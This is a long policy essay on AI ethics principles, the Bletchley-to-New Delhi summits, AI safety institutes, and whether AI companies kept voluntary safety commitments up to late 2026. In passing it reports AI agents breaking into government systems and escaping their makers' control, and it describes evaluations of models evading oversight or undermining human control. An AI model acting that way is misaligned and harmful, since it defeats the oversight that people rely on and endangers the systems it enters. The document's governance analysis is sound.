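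The best reply to this part is that AI is young. Medicine needed centuries, and nobody could expect AI to do the same within a few years of its first codes. Vague wording can also be useful early on, as Mittelstadt accepts, because it leaves room for a hospital and a police force to adopt different rules for fairness if they need them. But the American example doesn't show that principles become rules on their own. Congress passed the law first, and the commission that the law created then wrote the principles in the Belmont Report.

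Third, AI had no proven way to turn principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn principles into rules for particular cases. Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where there is less pressure to release a product quickly. The steps between principle and practice also need their own justification. For example, agreement on fairness doesn't show that a particular statistical test of fairness is the right one for a lending system.

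The OECD has since tried to fill this gap. In January 2026 it approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is meant to help companies put the AI principles into practice. The OECD sets out six steps, each with practical examples: build responsible conduct into company policies, identify actual and potential harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what the company has done, and help to provide a remedy where appropriate. This is a serious answer to the complaint that companies had only abstract words to work with. But it does not yet meet Mittelstadt's standard of a proven method, which requires evidence that companies that follow the steps do less harm.

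The last of the four problems, weak accountability, has the best evidence behind it. Doctors can lose their licences or be sued for malpractice, whereas software engineers mostly don't need a licence, and their professional bodies can do no more than expel them. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest of those bodies, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

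This evidence concerns codes for employees rather than public principles for an industry, so it applies only partly to the latter. It is also more hopeful than Mittelstadt's title might suggest, because it implies that principles can work once somebody enforces them. That is consistent with the paper's proposals, which include independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police facial recognition, and more attention to the ethics of whole businesses instead of individual engineers.

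A modest form of accountability has appeared since 2019. Anyone can bring a complaint to an office called a National Contact Point under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which the 2026 guidance also helps companies to follow. These offices offer mediation and must issue a final statement when a case ends (OECD, 2026). They can make recommendations, but the process depends on consent, and a complaint must be about the guidelines for multinationals, not directly about the AI principles. The Dumfries House Principles have no similar mechanism.

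The EU's AI Act is a bigger change. Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as successful if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users. The Act meets only part of this condition. It is a unified regulatory framework, and its preamble refers to the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, but it does not require AI companies to put users' interests before their own.

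### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means publishing ethical principles in order to look responsible and keep regulators away. This accusation is stronger than Mittelstadt's main argument, that principles would fail even if everyone who wrote them was sincere. But Mittelstadt also found the accusation "difficult to dismiss". A company can improve its reputation by signing up to vague principles without giving anything up, and politicians get a reason not to pass a law.

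The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in April 2019, after serving on the EU's expert group. Metzinger said the group had asked for red lines, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but industry representatives and others pressed for softer language. The published guidelines referred to "critical concerns" instead.

The strongest evidence against the charge, at least in its general form, is that the AI Act, which became law five years later, bans social scoring. The softened guidelines did not prevent the ban, and may well have helped by getting governments and companies used to the subject. The Act does not cover Metzinger's other example, because it doesn't apply to military systems.

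Companies produced a minority of the lists. In the sample that Jobin and colleagues studied, 23 documents came from companies and their alliances and 26 from government agencies and intergovernmental bodies. A ministry has less to gain than a company from keeping regulators away, though it might prefer publishing principles to drafting a difficult bill.

Principles can also give employees and critics a standard to hold a company to. Mittelstadt takes some hope from the protests at Google in 2018, when employees objected to a Pentagon contract, which the company then decided not to renew. But concern for its reputation restrains a company only while the public is watching, and employees who speak up risk their careers.

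Supporting the charge requires a case in which lawmakers held back because companies had published principles. Mittelstadt doesn't give one, and such a case would be hard to prove, because politicians rarely explain why they didn't introduce a bill. Britain and the EU both adhere to the same OECD principles. The EU went on to pass a comprehensive law, while Britain still had no AI bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, so the difference must lie mostly in their politics.

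## 2023 to early 2026: the Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

The OECD's principles did not cover the extreme risks that had concerned many people at Asilomar. Governments first addressed these risks together at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The 28 included China and the United States, as well as countries with few AI companies, such as Kenya, Rwanda and Chile. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

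### What the governments agreed

The declaration is mainly about frontier AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. Because the definition refers to "today", the threshold rises as models improve, and a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may no longer count three years later. This keeps the declaration from going out of date, but it also prevents anyone from drawing up a fixed list of the systems it covers.

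The governments thought such models could do great damage through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do things its makers never wanted and they might struggle to stop it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Asilomar list had referred to "catastrophic or existential risks", but the governments used only the word "catastrophic". The United States and China both accepted this wording, although they agreed on very little about technology in 2023.

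They then set themselves an agenda with two parts:

1. Identify the risks that concern them all, and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks as AI becomes more capable.
2. Develop "respective risk-based policies" in each country, along with more transparency from companies, better ways to test models, and more expertise inside government.

Only the first part is really a joint project. In the second, each government makes its own policy and works with the others "as appropriate", and the declaration accepts that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. No government had to change any law, which is probably why governments as different as those of China, the United States and the EU could all agree to it. But this flexibility would also make it very hard to show that a government had broken its commitments.

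The governments also demanded little of companies. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" to ensure safety, including through testing, but only "encourage[d]" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

### The King's address

The King had a state visit to Kenya, so the delegates watched an address he had recorded at Buckingham Palace before leaving. In the address, which Elston quotes at length, the King compared the rise of AI to the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom and the harnessing of fire, and hoped it would help cure cancer and produce clean energy. He also mentioned "models that some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding".

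His concerns were closer to everyday life than the declaration's passage on catastrophic harm. He wanted those responsible to protect people's privacy and livelihoods, keep democracies safe and make sure that everyone shares in the benefits. He called for the same "sense of urgency, unity and collective strength" that he saw in the response to climate change. Governments cooperate on climate change under treaties, with regular reports from each country on its emissions, but the Bletchley summit produced no comparable arrangement for AI.

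In 2025 the King gave Jensen Huang of Nvidia the text of the address. The BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers* quotes Huang as concluding that the King "obviously cares very deeply about AI safety".

### The agreement on testing

A smaller group, which did not include China, met on the second day and agreed on more practical measures. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The group backed testing new models for dangers to national security and society before and after release, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models.

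The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading models are developed in the United States. Britain had no claim to see an American model before its release, however good its testing team was, and this weakness became obvious in 2026.

Participants also discussed stronger measures, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists as matters for later summits. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Others suggested governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or should test models during training. Participants also talked about limits on how often a machine may fail and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.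 None of the three later summits adopted these ideas. The nearest equivalent to the off-switch is the override mechanism in the OECD's 2024 revision.

### The critics and the organisers' replies

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The closest thing to a government reply in the chair's summary is its statement that civil society leaders were among the roughly 150 people who attended, and that a broader range of people had joined discussions beforehand. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, hosted those discussions. None of these four bodies represents the workers the letter was about.

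Other critics objected to the choice of subject. The same letter argued that AI was already harming people. In the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, four British academies were more conciliatory, asking for systems to deal with both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

The organisers accepted the point in principle. Participants noted that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones, and said current harms such as discrimination and election disinformation deserve the same energy and urgency. Britain and its partners, including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. The chair's summary gave Britain's new AI Safety Institute a broad remit, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of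 control.

The government dropped that last assurance in February 2025, when it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. People who had feared in 2023 that present harms would be a lower priority had some reason to feel vindicated.

Peta Masters, a computer scientist at King's College London, was suspicious of the companies' influence. In the university's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Masters said it was in the leading developers' interests to "mystify non-specialists" and to overclaim. The charge of overclaiming now looks weak, at least about AI's capabilities, since by the autumn of 2026 AI agents were breaking into government computer systems. The point about mystification is stronger, because outsiders still largely depend on the companies for access to the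 models and for an account of what happens inside them.

Finally, the summit imposed no duties on anyone. Sunak had defended this approach in a speech on 26 October 2023, saying that Britain would not rush to regulate because it is hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understands. This was a fair argument for waiting a while, and the summit did at least set up ways to learn more. But the same argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because each new generation of models brings new things to understand.

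### Where the institutions stand in late 2026

The British institute, part of the science department, is the most substantial result of Bletchley. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls it "highly effective" and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, a figure from the department's own annual report. The institute has also attracted technical experts to government at lower salaries than companies pay. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free software for testing models. This is better evidence of quality, because they could have chosen other software. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

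However, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. The institute regained access after 17 days. The request was arguably consistent with the 2023 agreement on testing, which gave each government the main role in testing models built in its own country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents.

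The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Burnham read from in Parliament. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. At Bletchley, governments had worried that they did not fully understand what the models could do. Three years of testing have taught them a good deal about that, but they still do not know how to keep the next models under control.

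The American institute has had a much harder time. The Biden administration announced it during the week of the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

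Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, or that the centre will tone them down to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both groups could be right, but outsiders can hardly judge while the centre publishes nothing. The White House has been similarly secretive about its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text.

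The International AI Safety Report has been steadier. At Bletchley, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Like the UN's reports on climate science, it collects evidence without recommending policy.

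Since then the UN has created a scientific panel of its own, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers the panel's first publication, on 1 July 2026, which deals with jobs, human rights and culture as well as security. The two projects overlap, and governments may not need both, though the UN panel can claim to represent every region. Its most useful contribution so far may be its point that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until the evidence is conclusive. That is a good argument against Sunak's reason for holding back on legislation.

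### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Bletchley governments wanted to meet again, and three more summits had followed by early 2026. The word "safety" was in the name of the Bletchley summit but not in the names of the later ones, which is a fair indication of how the subject changed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the statement | United States | Britain | China | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Understanding the risks of frontier AI |
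| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sharing access and benefits |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. The leaders who had agreed on testing at Bletchley issued a declaration that gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety, and they agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Ministers from a larger group of countries went further than Bletchley by planning to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals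 ready before the next summit, in France. Sixteen AI companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the text, whose title includes the phrase "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". DW (2025) reported that the signatories called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, so safety was only one of seven qualities they listed. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* found that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The summit did give new attention to AI's demand for energy, whereas governments at Bletchley had mentioned climate mainly as a problem that AI might help to solve.

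*France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that widening the agenda made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment. The country announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. A tougher text might have satisfied Britain but would have made the Americans even less likely to sign. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported strong criticism of both governments, at a time when leading politicians wanted to cut "red tape" for AI.

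Both countries came back a year later. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the global South, and India used it to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States and China among the endorsers of the closing declaration, along with Britain and with Russia, which had not taken part in Bletchley. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, so a few more probably joined afterwards.

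The declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development among the pillars' subjects. The governments present security as a way to build trust and so get more out of AI. The declaration makes no concrete commitments, but it refers to several voluntary projects, such as one to pool research capabilities across countries, and stresses respect for national sovereignty.

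All this made the New Delhi text easy to endorse. The Trump administration had objected to regulation in Paris but had no reason to object this time. Britain's change of mind is harder to explain. It said it had not signed in Paris because the declaration lacked practical clarity, yet it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which had no concrete commitments. Perhaps it mattered more to Britain that the United States was now signing.

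*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. The shift partly answered critics who had said in 2023 that Bletchley neglected poorer countries and everyday concerns, since the New Delhi summit was largely about access and took place in a country of more than a billion people. But within months the hazards were no longer just theoretical. AI agents were escaping their makers' control often enough for President Trump to ask the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

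The new emphasis didn't do much to redistribute power either. Many had hoped that New Delhi would show how middle powers could shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies did not keep most of the gains. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and some who had hoped for real change left with mixed feelings. It seems that getting governments to promise anything can be just as hard when a summit drops the subject of catastrophic risk.

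### The next meetings

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the government has given equal weight to AI's role in driving progress and to its reliable and responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is in charge of carrying out the plans. Switzerland expects to spend about six million francs and has ruled out any influence for sponsors, which is sensible because AI companies will want to attend.

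The summits also now compete with other international forums. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke there for about forty governments and called for AI with human beings at the centre. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. The G20, where Burnham hopes to reach an agreement in 2027, is small enough to negotiate a text in detail, but it cannot make its decisions binding either.

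## 2023 to 2026: did AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

While governments were agreeing on declarations, the leading AI companies made voluntary commitments. These are better evidence than the declarations of whether non-binding texts work, because many of them concern specific actions that outsiders can look for. Critics of the Dumfries House Principles pointed to the companies' record in December 2026, and it partly supports them. But companies kept more of their promises than a sceptic might expect, especially when doing so was cheap or good for business.

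### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024. All six companies that Ditchley names as contributors to the Dumfries House text are therefore among the sixteen. In paraphrase, they promised to:

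1. test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders who try to make the system misbehave (known as red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound or an image;
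6. report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens to benefit from it.

The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so there were no deadlines. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Read strictly, a company releasing a less powerful model had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

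### How the sixteen companies scored

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators drawn from their original wording, and scored each company one or zero on each indicator. A company scored one only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

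The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The six Dumfries House contributors averaged about 72%, well above the rest.

Results for single indicators varied much more:

| What a company had to show | Companies, of 16 | What earned the point |
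|---|---|---|
| A public report on its model's capabilities | 16 | Ordinary product documentation, which companies have a market incentive to publish |
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 | Joining a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US institute |
| Red-teaming for every kind of risk on the list | 2 | Exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic |
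| Trust and safety teams with real resources or authority | 2 | Google's and Inflection's checks before launch |
| A programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 | Anthropic's security standard |
| Support for public understanding of AI | 0 | Nothing that any company had published |

How specific a promise was does not fully explain whether companies kept it. Offering rewards for reports of flaws is a specific act, and anyone can check a company's website for it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment and the average was 34%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, because this helps to sell the model. Commercial interest seems to have mattered at least as much as clear wording.

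Clearly worded promises were easier to judge. One commitment said only "protecting children", so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues came to doubt whether commitments this broad mean much.

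The highest average, 92% for watermarking, is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still the best result. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.

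A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail, though five did publish something about theirs.

A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the others. These companies may well have done most of the same things without the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence and suit each company's business, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. Companies could also use these reports to distinguish new measures from those they already had in place.

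### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories came from more countries than those at the White House. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China.

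AGORA's full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists what a company's framework should contain: thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, how the company will keep risks below them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This resembles a red line, although each company decides where to draw its own.

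Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. They probably would not have chosen the same week without a deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had no policy ten months after the deadline, and nobody penalised them.

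The deadline applied only to publishing the framework, which is the easiest part to verify. It is much harder to find out whether a company would hold back a profitable model, since the company may never face that choice in public.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Getting outsiders access to models before release had been a problem since Bletchley. Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that by late April 2024 three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access. The best-documented dispute came a year later and concerned Google.

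Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, was still missing. A Google spokesperson did not say when asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said Google had promised such reports in its White House commitments and again under the G7 code of conduct.

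Google had labelled the release "experimental". A model card appeared about a month later and gave little detail on outside testing. On 29 August PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories argued that a model counts as deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its label. They asked Google to define deployment that way, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say who had tested each model and when.

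Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had examined the model. But it confirmed that the institute received the model only after its release.

Whether this broke the Seoul promise depends on which part of it one reads:

- **Testing before release.** Companies must assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and their "home governments", but only "as appropriate". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google could therefore release a model before the British institute had seen it without clearly breaking this paragraph.
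- **Publishing the results.** Companies must be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. There is no deadline, so a report that came a month late was not late under the text.
- **Naming outsiders.** Companies must explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. The words "if at all" let a company test its models alone, but they do not let it keep quiet about having done so.

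The parliamentarians' case is strongest on the last of these. Google avoided a simple question about the institute for months and answered it only when a journalist asked about the letter. The wording allows Google to reply that it didn't have to explain every model, or do so by any particular date, but that is a weak defence for a company that helped to set the standard.

No one was responsible for deciding whether Google had complied. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that a parliamentarian asked the British government in July for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. Britain and South Korea had announced the commitments together, but Britain had no power to enforce them.

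### How companies changed their frameworks

A company can also stay within its framework by rewriting it. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches were expected to "evolve", and companies had only to explain the changes publicly. This was sensible when the science was young, but it also let a company relax a rule just as the rule was about to constrain it.

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework concentrates on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, but the condition still weakens its promise by making its caution depend on its least careful competitor.

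Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These were the most important commitments in the Seoul text because they were the only ones that could stop a model altogether.

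The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Mistral, one of the original Seoul signatories, failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

Unlike the study of the White House commitments, these grades reflect what reviewers consider good practice, so a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still fail. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not neutral about the companies that want to build it. But the finding on pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one.

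Anthropic had loosened its rule on stopping, but it also let outsiders see more of how it decides to continue. According to Signal and Syntax, an anonymous briefing site, Anthropic updated its framework on 29 April 2026 to give its independent governance body a larger role in outside reviews of its risk reports.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The newest promises concern outside checks on the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

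Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), apparently the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In it, they promise partnerships with outside evaluators, which is much weaker than promising them employee-like access.

Anthropic acted about a month after Amodei's proposal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices. METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

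OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements giving narrower access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

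Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo can publicly explain how OpenAI's restrictions limit its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

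Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

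Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concluded that OpenAI had plausibly kept its promise under the White House accord but not the one Altman made on 12 September. That seems right, because the accord asked only for a partnership with evaluators, while Altman had specified how much they would be able to see. Because his promise was more precise, critics could show that OpenAI had not yet kept it.

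Before Anthropic's arrangement with METR began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic socially to be independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

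METR's first results partly answer this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, a finding that an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published.

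However, readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, so the public now has a second opinion. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement still stands.

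### Promises that became legal duties

Some of what companies promised in Seoul is now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them, but they must publish their reasons for any changes.

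The September accord could also become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn it into regulation.

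## September to December 2026: how the Dumfries House text was drafted

Work on the Dumfries House Principles began in September 2026, the same month as the White House accord. At the time, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about whether their industry should slow down. That argument was the backdrop to the meeting that produced the principles and probably helps explain some of their careful wording, though the principles don't settle it.

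### The argument over slowing down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic early that month. *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon told colleagues in a message before leaving that unchecked development of superintelligent AI created "a risk of causing human extinction". When announcing the resignation, Coxon accused both companies of gambling with human life, the Associated Press reported.

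Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time several of the industry's leaders partly agreed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Gioino summarises it as an argument that the industry should deliberately slow the growth of its models' capabilities. Amodei was particularly worried that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI then warned in a social media post that AI progress "could go very badly", and called a slowdown "well worth the cost". Elon Musk of xAI also said publicly that he agreed with Amodei.

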